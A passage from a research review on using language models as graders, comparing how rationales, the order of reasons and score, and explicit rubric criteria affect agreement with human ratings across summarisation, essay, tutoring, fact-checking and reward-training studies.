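- *Rate-explain* tells the grader to start with the rating and then explain it.
- *Analyze-rate* tells the grader to analyse the text concisely against the criteria and then rate it.

For each text they drew 20 replies and averaged the ratings, so an analyze-rate score is an average over 20 rationales.

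The table gives Pearson correlations with the human ratings on SummEval. The last column is the simple mean of the other four, and the first row adds G-Eval's generated steps.

| Instruction | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated steps, score only | 0.450 | 0.370 | 0.319 | 0.403 | 0.39 |
| Score only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 | 0.35 |
| Free text | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 | 0.43 |
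| Rate-explain | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 | 0.50 |
| Analyze-rate | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 | 0.52 |

Generated steps raised the correlation with human ratings on three attributes and lowered it on fluency. On Topical-Chat they made no significant difference except on groundedness (whether a reply uses the fact supplied with the conversation), where they lowered the correlation. Chiang and Lee find this unsurprising, since the steps often just paraphrase the criteria.

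Asking for reasons had a much larger effect. The correlation for coherence rose from 0.344 with a bare score to 0.635 when the analysis came first, and the correlation for consistency rose from 0.328 to 0.537. Consistency is the attribute closest to hallucination, because the human raters were told to penalise summaries with invented facts. Both ways of asking for reasons also beat G-Eval's form at lower sampling temperatures and with two different opening instructions added to the prompt. The paper recommends always asking ChatGPT to explain or analyse when rating.

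### Why would a later explanation help?

But in the rate-explain condition, the model gives its rating first, so the rating can't depend on the explanation. Its mean correlation with human ratings was still 0.50, compared with 0.52 for analyze-rate, and Chiang and Lee found neither order significantly better. So most of the gain on SummEval can't have come from the score depending on written reasons.

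The paper's explanation is that ChatGPT, when it has to explain a rating, tends to choose one that is easy to explain, and that ratings closer to human ones are easier to explain. The first claim is possible, because the request for an explanation is already in the prompt when the model writes the number, so it can change the number. The second claim needs more support than the paper gives it. A middling score is arguably the easiest to explain, since almost any text has one merit and one fault to mention. The paper also suggests that coherence improved most because it is harder for ChatGPT to rate, but with a bare score all four attributes had correlations between 0.328 and 0.361, so the results don't show that coherence was harder to rate than the others.

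Another explanation is that "scores ONLY" is a bad instruction, and the free-text condition supports this. Chiang and Lee found that most free-text replies contained only a number, although they had first assumed that free text did better because ChatGPT used the freedom to justify its ratings. The mean correlation still rose from 0.35 under score only to 0.43 under free text, about half of the total gain from analyze-rate.

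Wording doesn't explain every result. On relevance, free text did slightly worse than score-only, while rate-explain raised the correlation from 0.353 to 0.509. Free text also changes more than the format. Its question restates what the attribute means (for coherence, how well the sentences fit together), and some of its gain could come from that reminder.

The temperature tests are evidence against another possible explanation, that the instructions changed the spread of the 20 sampled ratings and so how much detail their average preserved. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3, which makes sampling less random, reduced G-Eval's correlation for coherence from 0.450 to 0.356, as expected if the average relied on that spread. Rate-explain's correlation fell only from 0.557 to 0.548.

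An experimenter could distinguish between the remaining accounts by asking for a rating followed by something irrelevant, such as a translation of the summary's first sentence. If that helped as much as asking for an explanation after the rating, the benefit would not depend on the explanation. Chiang and Lee had no such condition, so their result is good evidence that the closing instruction matters but fairly weak evidence that reasoning does.

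The Topical-Chat results don't support asking for reasons either. Pooled over all 360 replies, the mean correlation was 0.44 for score only, 0.54 for both free text and rate-explain, and 0.60 for analyze-rate. But the analyze-rate row looks like a copying error. Chiang and Lee calculated correlations both over the whole dataset and within each conversation, and the four analyze-rate figures are identical to three decimals under both methods. For the other instructions the two methods give different figures, such as 0.358 and 0.666 for groundedness under score only. If the analyze-rate figures are really the within-conversation ones, the means on that basis are 0.56 for score only, 0.63 for free text, 0.62 for rate-explain and 0.60 for analyze-rate. Analyze-rate would then be slightly better than score only and worse than free text.

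### Reasons that were much the same for every story

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Use of Large Language Models for Reference-Free Text Quality Evaluation*, got a less encouraging result with a slightly earlier version of the same model. They had ChatGPT score 1,000 short machine-written storylines from 0 to 100. There were five storylines for each of 200 openings, all with human ratings of overall quality. The default prompt described only the two ends of the scale and ended with the word "Score:". A second version told the model to give its reasons carefully before deciding on a score.

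The bare score had a Spearman correlation of 0.499 and a Pearson correlation of 0.517 with the human ratings. Both were lower when the reasons came first, at 0.472 and 0.508.

The loss is small, and part of it may come from how the model generated its replies. The bare scores came from greedy decoding, while the scores with reasons were averages over five randomly sampled replies. When Chen and colleagues sampled the bare scores too, the correlations dropped to 0.476 and 0.490. Compared with those sampled scores, adding reasons made no clear difference, lowering the Spearman correlation by 0.004 and raising the Pearson correlation by 0.018.

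ChatGPT's reasons were similar from one story to the next and mostly negative. Chen and colleagues argue that once it had written them, its score depended more on the reasons than on the story, so the scores came out lower and closer together. This narrowing was across different texts, whereas Wang and colleagues measured a narrowing of the score distribution for a single text. Narrowing across texts is worse for a grader that has to tell them apart.

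If this is right, the problem was that the grader kept to its reasons. A complaint that the plot is thin and the ending abrupt may be true of nearly every storyline in the collection, so a score that follows from it can contain little information about the particular story. The decision link holds, and the grounding link may also hold, but the rationale leaves out the differences between the texts.

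The diagnosis is based on reading the reasons and comparing the spread of scores. Nobody swapped the reasons between stories to see whether the scores changed with them. A separate test with pairs of stories gives the diagnosis some support. When ChatGPT had to give reasons before choosing the better story, it declared more ties, often after concluding that both stories were equally poor, and it agreed less with the human preferences.

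The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Chiang and Lee measured their large gains against a prompt that allowed only a number, whereas Chen and colleagues' default prompt has no such restriction and is closer to the free-text condition. Compared with free text, analyze-rate gains 0.09 on SummEval and possibly nothing on Topical-Chat. The story prompt also gave the grader very little to reason from, since it defined only a worthless story and a perfect one. A summary can be checked against its article, which gives the grader at least something definite to write about.

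### Marking and tutoring with newer graders

In essay marking, agreement between model and human scores varies so much between studies that comparing bare scores in one study with scores given with reasons in another can't show whether written reasons help. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) cites a synthesis of 65 studies in which this agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, ranged from 0.00 to 0.97.

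Rangel and Davalos held the prompt fixed and varied the model. They had 18 open-weight models score 1,000 essays by American students in grades 6 to 10, on a scale from 1 to 6. Each model returned a score and then a one-sentence rationale, as in rate-explain, though some also reasoned at length before the score. Among the 11 models with measured usage, Gemma-4-31B had the shortest output, at 62 tokens per essay, and Kimi-K2.6 had the longest, at 1,862. Gemma had the better agreement, with a kappa of 0.578 against Kimi's 0.493, but across all 11 models the rank correlation between output length and kappa works out to about −0.04.

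This shows that long deliberation is a poor sign of a good marker, but reasoning could still help with marking essays, because the models differ in far more than how much they write. The models also still avoided extreme scores when an explanation was promised. They gave a 2, 3 or 4 in 97% of cases, compared with 85% for the human raters, and gave an average of 4.00 to essays that humans rated 6.

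*ELMES+* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a system for evaluating how well language models teach, was used to compare scores from the same graders with and without an instruction to analyse before scoring. In the hardest scenario, a model asks questions to lead a simulated student towards a solution. Eleven education experts scored the dialogues of four such tutors on a five-point scale without knowing which model was which, and several model graders scored the same dialogues both ways. The instruction shifted GPT-4.1's scores by 0.992 towards the experts' scores, but made only a marginal difference for the other graders.

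A shift of nearly one point on a five-point scale is large, but it concerns the average score. GPT-4.1 had scored the four tutors about 1.07 points below the experts in the main comparison, so it may simply have become less severe. Adding or subtracting a constant can correct the average without written reasons, as Sunkavalli's correction of essay scores showed. Showing the graders examples that experts had already scored improved alignment consistently, while the instruction to reason helped only some graders.

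*LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026) compared exam marks that GPT-5 gave directly with marks from a pipeline that split the marking into a sequence of steps. The direct marks agreed better with the human marker, with a concordance correlation of 0.81. This measure is similar to Pearson correlation but also drops when one marker is more generous. The result is only indirect evidence about written reasons, because a pipeline changes more than a request for reasons does, but it suggests that breaking the work into explicit steps does not always bring a grader closer to a teacher.

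### Closer to which humans?

Following a rubric brings a grader closer to human raters only if the raters followed the same rubric. Chiang and Lee found this by accident when they used the fluency prompt released with G-Eval. Its criteria differed a good deal from those given to the human raters, and its scale ran from 1 to 3 instead of 1 to 5. With that prompt, the correlation with human ratings fell significantly for analyze-rate, in which ChatGPT writes an analysis before it scores. They explain that ChatGPT tends to keep to the stated criteria when it analyses first, so the mismatched criteria led it away from the human scores. If so, the lower agreement is a reassuring sign that ChatGPT was not inventing its own criteria.

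Human scores on the essays had a rank correlation of 0.73 with length, compared with 0.42 for the typical model. A formula that used only word count, calibrated on 100 human-scored essays, reached a kappa of 0.688, higher than any of the 18 models achieved unaided. Adding length to the average of the three best models gave a kappa of 0.758, slightly above the 0.745 reported for two human raters. No instruction to write reasons has produced as large a gain in essay agreement. Rangel and Davalos point out that models which give less weight to length may be closer to what the rubric describes. A rationale that kept a grader to the rubric could easily lower its agreement with these raters and still be an improvement.

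### A confusion that a rationale reduced

*When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) examines the basis of models' answers as well as their accuracy. The task is labelling rather than rating, so it bears on graders only by analogy. It uses NormAd-ETI, a benchmark of 2,615 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries, in which a model has to say whether someone's behaviour is acceptable, unacceptable or neither. "Neither" is correct when the rule supplied with the story is irrelevant to it. The labels therefore mix two questions, whether the rule applies and whether the person followed it, so Singh, Pathak and colleagues asked models the first question separately.

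Suppose the rule is that guests take off their shoes, and a guest in the story keeps them on. The rule applies, and the guest broke it. If a model answers "the rule does not apply", its assessment of the guest's behaviour has affected its answer about whether the rule is relevant. Singh and colleagues measured this error by comparing how often a model answered "the rule does not apply" for stories where the person broke the rule and for stories where the person followed it. The rule applies in both groups, so the two rates should be equal.

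For Gemma-4B, a small open model from Google, the gap was 56.0 percentage points when the prompt included the specific rule. It fell to 15.2 points when the model had to write a short rationale before answering. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6, run without its built-in reasoning, the gap was −0.4 points without a rationale and stayed within about two points of zero with one.

Each condition was run only once, and Gemma's two runs used different software, one of which allowed only a single token of output. The 40.8-point drop is probably too large for these limitations to explain fully, but results from one small model and one strong one can't establish a general rule. The result is still valuable because the rationale removed most of a serious confusion while the other measures changed only modestly. An experimenter who looked only at overall accuracy could have concluded that the rationale did very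 little.

### Weak graders, strong graders and the kind of question

A grader's strength doesn't fully explain whether written reasons help. The results for Gemma and GPT-5.6 fit a pattern in which reasons help weak graders and make no difference to strong ones, and so do the hard comparisons in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*. But reasons hurt Wang and colleagues' small graders in pointwise scoring and helped the same models in pairwise ranking.

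The kind of question seems to matter as much. Written reasons helped small models most when the answer depended on an intermediate judgment that a quick reply can skip, such as whether a rule is relevant or how two responses differ. They helped least, or did harm, when the grader had to place a single text on a fine scale of general quality, as with the storylines. A weak model's remarks about general quality are likely to be generic or mistaken, and the score based on them is then flawed too. This explanation fits the results fairly well, but it comes from comparing experiments with different prompts, scales and averaging methods. None of them varied the model and the task together while keeping everything else the same.

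For strong graders, there is little evidence that prompting for a rationale improves agreement with human ratings. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it sometimes raised GPT-4o's agreement and sometimes lowered it. GPT-4.1 showed a large shift, but in its average severity and in one tutoring scenario. The comparison is also getting harder to run, because many current models reason before answering whether or not the prompt asks them to. That built-in reasoning may help, as *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found with small Qwen 3 models, but it means that even a "bare" score from such a model follows some reasoning. Adding a request for a rationale then tests the effect of a second round of reasoning, and the 2023 gains are a poor guide to that effect.

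## Does it matter whether the reasons come before or after the score?

Chiang and Lee found that asking ChatGPT for reasons can change its score even when the reasons come after the score. Comparing scores given with and without reasons therefore doesn't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of asking for them. A better comparison is to request both a score and reasons each time and change only their order, because the score can depend on the written reasons only when they come first.

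Let $S_{\text{bare}}$ be the average score when the grader gives no reasons, $S_{\text{after}}$ the average when the reasons follow the score, and $S_{\text{before}}$ the average when they precede it. Then

$$S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{bare}} = (S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{bare}}) + (S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}})$$

Asking a grader for reasons can affect its score, and so can having it write those reasons before scoring. An experiment that only compares scores given after reasons with scores given without reasons measures the sum of these two effects.

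Swapping the order of the reasons and the score is an imperfect test of whether order matters. A model that has already written a 3 will tend to write reasons for a 3, so the reasons may differ between the two orders even when the prompts ask for the same content. Researchers also often change the requested content along with the order. For instance, *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) compares a direct verdict followed by a brief explanation with a verdict given after notes and scores on four criteria. Any difference between the two could come from the criteria rather than the order.

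### Two fields in a different order

*LLM as a Scorer* (Chen, Chu and Nakayama, 2024) reports the cleanest comparison of the two orders, in a small experiment on dialogues written by a language model. The researchers grouped the dialogues into 25 sets of four to six, each set with at least one problem, such as repetition or a contradiction between dialogues. Four OpenAI models rated every set ten times on a scale from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). The models replied in JSON, and the researchers switched the order of the "score" and "reasons" fields.

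The table shows the mean ratings for three of the models, with the difference split as above.

| Grader | Score only | Score, then reasons | Reasons, then score | Effect of asking | Effect of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | 4.03 | 4.66 | 5.78 | +0.63 | +1.12 |
| gpt-4-0613 | 3.13 | 3.26 | 5.34 | +0.13 | +2.08 |
| gpt-4-1106 | 6.74 | 7.69 | 7.54 | +0.95 | −0.15 |

The two versions of GPT-4, released five months apart, behave quite differently. With the older one, asking for an explanation after the score hardly changed the rating, but asking for it first added two points. With the newer one, asking for reasons raised the rating by about a point, whether they came before or after the score. If the newer model's scores without reasons had been compared only with its reasons-first scores, the gain of 0.80 could easily have been credited to the reasoning.

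None of this shows that either order is more accurate. Chen, Chu and Nakayama collected no human ratings, so nobody knows whether the dialogues deserved a 3 or a 5. The test included no sound dialogues, so higher scores may reflect either more careful grading or a tendency to find fault with everything. The prompt also told the models to "point out the issues" in the reasons field, and a grader that has just listed complaints may well choose a more severe score.

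Order may matter more when the prompt includes special rules, though the evidence comes from only one dialogue set. The original prompt had five such rules, one of which told the grader to prioritize the number of issues over their impact. When the researchers removed the rules and rated the dialogue set 50 times, most scores fell and the differences between the formats shrank. Counting issues is easier after listing them, so giving reasons first would help the grader apply a rule like this.

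### Prompted graders and human labels

Measuring accuracy requires human scores for comparison. In *Exploring LLM Prompting Strategies for Joint Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation*, Stahl, Nehring and colleagues (2024) had Mistral-7B, a small open model, score school essays from ASAP, a public collection of 12,980 essays in eight sets, each with its own task and rubric. Agreement with the human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, averaged 0.527 when the model wrote feedback for the student before scoring and 0.517 when it scored first. When the model had to explain the score instead of advising the student, agreement averaged 0.533 with the explanation first and 0.513 with the score first.

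Both differences favour putting the reasons first, but they are averages of much larger differences, in both directions, on individual essay sets. Putting the feedback first lowered kappa from 0.510 to 0.388 on one set and raised it from 0.489 to 0.622 on another. The researchers also chose the best combination of wording and persona (such as a teacher's assistant) separately for each format, using a different portion of the essays, so the prompts they compared can differ in more than order. A prompt that asked for only a score, with the score range but no rubric, reached 0.529, so the written reasons and the rubric together added at most 0.004.

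The gap was wider in *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (Jia, Komma and colleagues, 2024). The grader was Falcon-7b-instruct, another small open model, and it rated dialogues from an internal Amazon dataset that people had rated from 1 to 5. The Spearman correlation with the human ratings was 0.10 when the model rated first and 0.23 when it analysed first. When it rated first, it labelled nearly every dialogue unsatisfactory and identified only 1% of the satisfactory ones, compared with 39% when it analysed first.

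Here too, the prompts differed in more than order. Both described the five levels of the scale, but the analysis-first prompt also listed four things to look at, including the user's goal and feedback. Such a list could easily help a model that otherwise gives almost everything a low rating. Jia and colleagues' own explanation is that the scores matched the stated reasons when the analysis came first, but didn't always when the rating came first.

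In an earlier comparison, Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023, *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*) asked GPT-4 to rate the truth of political statements from 0 to 100. They counted a rating as correct if it fell on the same side of the midpoint as the verdict of PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation. On the 1,267 statements in the LIAR test set, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 was right 62.9% of the time when it gave its score before its explanation, and 64.9% when the explanation came first.

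A difference of two percentage points is about 25 statements. The explain-first prompt also included a request for "a thorough analysis", and the model wrote about 314,000 tokens in response, compared with 118,000 when the score came first. So the extra accuracy, if it is real, may have come from the analysis being longer rather than from it coming first. Changing the model version made more difference than changing the order, since the March version reached 68.4% with the same explain-first prompt.

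*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) tested both orders with three models on AVeriTeC, a fact-checking benchmark. This is a labelling task, but like grading, it requires deciding whether a text has enough support. Putting the justification first raised the accuracy of LLaMA 3.1 8B from 69.7% to 72.5% and lowered that of Qwen3-8B from 89.5% to 88.0%. The two models are about the same size and had the same task, so neither factor can explain the opposite effects.

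The remaining model, LLaDA-8B, gained 2.8 points with the justification first, but probably not because it reasoned before deciding. LLaDA is a diffusion model, which fills in all parts of its reply over a series of steps instead of writing from left to right, so the order of the text is a poor guide to the order of its decisions. In both orders, it settled on a verdict within the first few steps, well before it had finished the justification. Longer deliberation didn't help either. Accuracy was 86.6% at the lowest setting for extra deliberation and 73.8% at the highest.

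### A trained scorer that did better scoring first

Do, Ryu and Lee (2025), in *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring*, got the opposite result on essays with a grader they had trained, RaDME. They used the ASAP essays with human scores for separate traits such as content, organisation and word choice. A large teacher model, Llama 3.1 70B, received each essay with its human scores and wrote a one-sentence rationale for every score. A much smaller model, T5-large, then learned to produce both the score and the rationale for one trait at a time.

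The researchers trained one version of the small model to write the score before the rationale, another to write the rationale first, and a third to give only the score. Averaged over 11 traits, kappa was 0.711 with the score first, 0.682 with the rationale first and 0.664 with no rationale. The score-first version beat the rationale-first version on every trait. The largest gap, 0.623 against 0.524, was on "voice", which the raters had scored for only one of the eight essay tasks.

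Do and colleagues suggest that the small model learns to choose scores it can justify. But in the score-first version, the model writes the score before the rationale, so any benefit from the rationales must come from training. Learning to produce them may have taught the model which features of an essay go with which scores.

*Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2024) provides fairly strong evidence for this reading, though on multiple-choice questions rather than essays. The researchers too trained small models on a larger model's rationales. They tested three small models on three sets of questions, and in all nine combinations the models performed better when the rationale came after the answer than before it.

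They then shuffled the words of each rationale into nonsense and trained the models again. This did almost no harm when the rationale came after the answer. On a set of common-sense questions, the accuracy of GPT-2, one of the small models, fell from 70.9% to 69.6%, still well above the 63.1% it reached without rationales. But accuracy fell from 67.2% to 34.6% when the shuffled rationale came before the answer. A rationale placed after the answer can therefore be useful in training as long as it contains the right words, even if they don't form an argument.

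The teacher's rationales may also have put the rationale-first version of RaDME at a disadvantage. The teacher, Llama, already had the score when it wrote "the essay lacks a clear and logical structure", so its rationales explain a known score. A small model that has to begin with such a sentence must generate "lacks" or "demonstrates" before it gives a score, and that word largely determines the score. In effect, the model still scores first, but in prose and with more chances for error. There was a good reason to show Llama the scores, since its own agreed poorly with the human ones (0.401).

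### Verdicts as rewards

By far the largest experiment on order is by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. They studied graders that supply rewards for training another model, and they measured both the verdicts and what the trained models learned from them. The grader reads a question, a response and a single criterion, and answers true or false. With $z_k = 1$ if the response meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, the reward is

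$$\text{reward} = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of the criterion, which is negative when the criterion describes a fault.

The grader wrote a critique and then the verdict, the verdict and then a critique, or the verdict alone. The prompts are nearly the same, although the critique-first prompt calls for an explanation and the verdict-first prompt for a "brief justification". The graders were the small Qwen2.5-3B and the more capable GPT-OSS-20B. Each grader trained two small models, on medical questions and on scientific ones. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then scored the trained models on two medical and two scientific tests.

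Each cell gives the test score after training with critique-first, verdict-first and verdict-only grading, in that order.

| Trained model | Grader | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.140 / 0.153 / 0.149 | 0.266 / 0.275 / 0.257 | 0.371 / 0.414 / 0.398 | 0.302 / 0.346 / 0.340 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.260 / 0.261 / 0.254 | 0.313 / 0.324 / 0.324 | 0.558 / 0.572 / 0.553 | 0.516 / 0.528 / 0.516 |
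| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.158 / 0.160 / 0.156 | 0.280 / 0.282 / 0.285 | 0.383 / 0.366 / 0.367 | 0.334 / 0.334 / 0.332 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.261 / 0.261 / 0.262 | 0.321 / 0.325 / 0.323 | 0.557 / 0.571 / 0.561 | 0.522 / 0.521 / 0.515 |

Verdict-first grading produced the best trained model, or tied for it, in 12 of the 16 settings: all eight with the small grader, but only four of the eight with GPT-OSS-20B. Its average gain over critique-first grading was 0.018 with the small grader and less than 0.001 with the larger one, so the result mainly concerns the small grader. Many of the individual differences are no bigger than the variation between repeated training runs.

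Zhang and colleagues suggest that an inaccurate critique can anchor a weak grader's verdict. The grounding link would then fail while the decision link held. Putting the verdict first avoids this error. GPT-OSS-20B presumably writes fewer inaccurate critiques, so putting the verdict first would help it less. It is also built to reason before it answers. If it did so here, some reasoning came before the verdict in every format, and the order of the visible fields would matter less.

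Anchoring is a plausible explanation, but it doesn't explain why verdict-first grading also beat verdict-only grading with the small grader, by 0.010 on average. Neither format puts a critique before the verdict that could anchor it, and the training used only the verdicts. Asking for a justification may have changed the verdicts, as it seems to have changed ChatGPT's ratings in Chiang and Lee's rate-explain condition, or the difference may be partly noise. A direct test of anchoring would check whether the small grader's wrong verdicts follow wrong critiques, which these training results can't show.

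The number of tied rewards doesn't explain the difference between the trained models. The training method compares eight responses to the same question and gets no signal from comparing two with equal rewards, so a format that produces fewer ties could train a better model. With the small grader, however, critique-first grading trained worse models even though it produced the fewest ties in all four combinations of trained model and subject (in one of them, 36.3% of pairs against 43.7% for verdict-first). Some of its extra distinctions between responses were probably errors.

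The researchers also repeated the comparison with a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both grader and trained model. Verdict-first grading beat critique-first grading on three of four tests, by 0.009 at most. On the fourth, RaR-Medicine, it lost by 0.035, more than the three gains combined. These results don't seem to support a general rule.

### More accurate, or more generous?

Zhang and colleagues saved responses from the training runs and compared the graders' verdicts with reference labels. Verdict-first grading had the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. It was more generous than critique-first grading, but not necessarily more discerning, because it correctly recognised more of the cases that deserved a favourable verdict and fewer of those that didn't.

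Generosity alone can raise accuracy. If a share $\pi$ of cases deserve a favourable verdict, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{TNR}$$

where TPR is the proportion of deserving cases the grader accepts and TNR is the proportion of undeserving cases it rejects. Suppose 70% of cases are deserving. A grader that accepts 80% of those and rejects 70% of the others is 77% accurate. If it becomes more generous, and accepts 88% but rejects only 60%, its accuracy rises to about 80%. It also now gives undeserved credit in 40% of the undeserving cases instead of 30%. Those are the cases in which a grader may be crediting something that isn't in the response, so higher accuracy could go along with more hallucinated ratings.

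The reference labels are a majority vote of three stronger models, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, with no human labels. If those models tend to rate too generously, a grader that does the same will look accurate. GPT-OSS-120B also scored the trained models on the final tests, so any bias it has could favour the same format in both the labels and the test scores.

Another measure was critique–verdict consistency, for which GPT-OSS-120B judged whether each critique supported its verdict. Verdict-first grading was more consistent than critique-first grading in seven of eight settings. By contrast, Jia and colleagues found that Falcon's scores often failed to match the reasons written after them. When Pelrine and colleagues checked 50 of GPT-4's explanations by hand, all of them fitted the score. Falcon may have lacked the ability to write a convincing defence of a given verdict.

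High consistency between score and reasons is weaker evidence for score-first grading than it seems. A score that comes first can't satisfy the decision link, however well the reasons fit. The score-first output in the leaf example was perfectly consistent, but its rating was hallucinated. An inconsistent rationale-first output at least warns the user that something went wrong.

The results for stability were mixed. Verdict-only grading gave the most repeatable answers when the grader judged the same case five times. The researchers also changed the standard of evidence in the prompt, from counting only what is directly observable in the response to accepting whatever the response as a whole reasonably supports. Verdicts changed least under verdict-first grading in seven of eight settings. The researchers count this as robustness, but a grader may also give the same verdict under a strict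 standard and a lenient one because it isn't applying the standard closely enough.

### Why the studies disagree

Separating training from prompting resolves part of the conflict. RaDME shows that a small model learns more from rationales placed after the score, and Wadhwa and colleagues' results with shuffled words suggest that this has little to do with reasoning. These findings concern training, so they don't show which order works better when prompting an existing model.

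Among prompted graders, model size doesn't predict whether writing the reasons first helps. Falcon-7b and Qwen2.5-3B are both weak, yet it seemed to help Falcon and hurt Qwen. A rough calculation may explain why. Suppose a grader's quick verdict is right with probability $a$, its rationale is right with probability $q$, and a verdict that follows a rationale is right exactly when the rationale is. Writing the reasons first then helps when $q > a$ and hurts when $q < a$. Falcon's quick ratings were so poor that almost any analysis could improve on them. Qwen had the easier task of judging whether a response meets one criterion, and its quick verdict may well have been better than its critique. None of these experiments measured $q$, so this explanation is a guess.

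The kind of judgment probably matters for the same reason. An essay score or a count of problems across several dialogues combines many observations, and a quick number is likely to miss some of them. A single yes-or-no criterion leaves less to combine. The fact-checking results don't fit this explanation neatly, because LLaMA and Qwen3 moved in opposite directions on the same yes-or-no task. But Qwen3's quick verdicts were already right 89.5% of the time, so justifications had much more room to lower its accuracy than to raise it.

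The studies also measure success differently. Stahl and colleagues measured agreement with human markers, while the count of 12 out of 16 reflects how well other models learned from the verdicts. When Zhang and colleagues switched their graders from true-or-false verdicts to ratings from 0 to 10, the ratings trained the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons but were not consistently more accurate. Generous, steady rewards may be good for training even if a teacher would disagree with many of the individual verdicts.

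## How much of the gain comes from the criteria rather than the reasoning?

Requiring a criterion-bound rationale gives a grader a standard to apply and makes it write an argument. If its scores move closer to human ones, either could be the cause. Suppose a grader that hasn't seen the rubric for the leaf question gives the student 3 out of 3. It might give a 2 once it reads that one point depends on naming red and blue light, even if it returns only a number.

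Separating the two takes four prompts. Let $A$ be the agreement with human scores under each.

| | Score only | Reasons, then score |
|---|---|---|
| No criteria | $A_{00}$ | $A_{01}$ |
| Criteria | $A_{10}$ | $A_{11}$ |

The criteria add $A_{10} - A_{00}$ when the grader writes no reasons and $A_{11} - A_{01}$ when it writes them. These two figures can differ, so their average is a fair summary. The corresponding average for the reasons makes up the rest of the total gain, $A_{11} - A_{00}$.

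Most studies test only some of the four combinations of with or without criteria and with or without written reasons. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested all four. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, did not test reasons without criteria, and Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel (2024), in *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*, did not test criteria without reasons. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, removed the standard in stages, but varied how much the graders reasoned internally, not whether they wrote reasons.

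### The one complete comparison

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada had GPT-4o score responses from BiGGen-Bench, where every task has its own hand-written criteria and descriptions of five score levels. They averaged five sampled scores per response and calculated the correlation with human scores. They also ran each prompt with and without a reference answer.

| What the grader saw | Score only | Reasons, then score |
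|---|---|---|
| Neither criteria nor reference answer | 0.422 | 0.487 |
| Reference answer | 0.570 | 0.591 |
| Criteria | 0.641 | 0.638 |
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.664 | 0.666 |

Without a reference answer, adding both criteria and reasons raised the correlation by 0.216. By the averaging rule above, 0.185 of that (about 86%) came from the criteria and 0.031 (about 14%) from the reasons. With a reference answer, the total gain was only 0.096, but the split was nearly the same.

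The gains from criteria and from written reasons overlap, which the averages don't show. Writing reasons added 0.065 when the grader had neither criteria nor a reference answer, and nothing once it had criteria. A plausible explanation is that writing helps a grader work out what a good response would contain, a step it can skip when the prompt already states the standard.

The design's one real strength is that it apparently separates the effect of writing reasons from the effect of being asked for them, which complicated the 2023 experiments with ChatGPT. To get a bare score, the researchers put the result marker directly after the feedback heading, leaving the model no room to write feedback, but they appear to have kept the request for feedback in the prompt.

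The "no criteria" prompt still told the grader to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, so the experiment compares specific criteria with general ones. That prompt also asked for a short explanation, while the prompt with criteria asked for detailed feedback. Longer explanations without criteria might have done somewhat better than 0.487. The comparison with bare scores used only GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

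Reasons improved consistency more than criteria did. Yamauchi and colleagues measured how closely the five sampled scores agreed using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for random scores. On a second benchmark, which includes answers designed to mislead graders, alpha when the grader had no reference answer was 0.650 with neither criteria nor reasons and 0.647 with criteria alone. It rose to 0.811 with reasons alone and 0.869 with both. The experiment had no human scores for this benchmark, so we don't know whether the more consistent scores were also better.

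### Exam questions with and without the official answer

Lin used 24 open-ended questions from three Taiwanese national examinations, including short answers, essays, and drawings that the test-taker described in words. GPT-5.6 Sol, a top model, had already extracted any official answers and scoring criteria from the published exam files. The six graders were two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each run at low, medium and high reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

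The same six also wrote the answers. Lin added a blank answer sheet and a sheet of official answers, and every grader marked all eight sheets three times.

With the full rubric, the choice of grading model hardly affected the scores. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences between graders explained 0.2%. Answering at higher effort raised Luna's own marks by 0.143 of full marks, but grading at higher effort changed the marks either model gave by at most 0.006. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the more expensive models from the same two families, gave almost the same scores as the cheaper graders.

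Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions to see what each part contributed (an ablation). The first ablation removed the criteria and level descriptions but kept the official answer. The intraclass correlation between graders was 0.888, compared with 0.880 with the full rubric, and scores rose by only 1.6% of full marks.

In the second ablation, the graders were not given the official answer either. The intraclass correlation fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 0.074. Even the sheet of official answers no longer got full marks, averaging 0.957. The graders still told good answers from bad on a mathematics question and a civics question, where they could work out the answer themselves. On questions they could check only against the official answer, the spread between the six writers' scores shrank to about a third of its earlier size.

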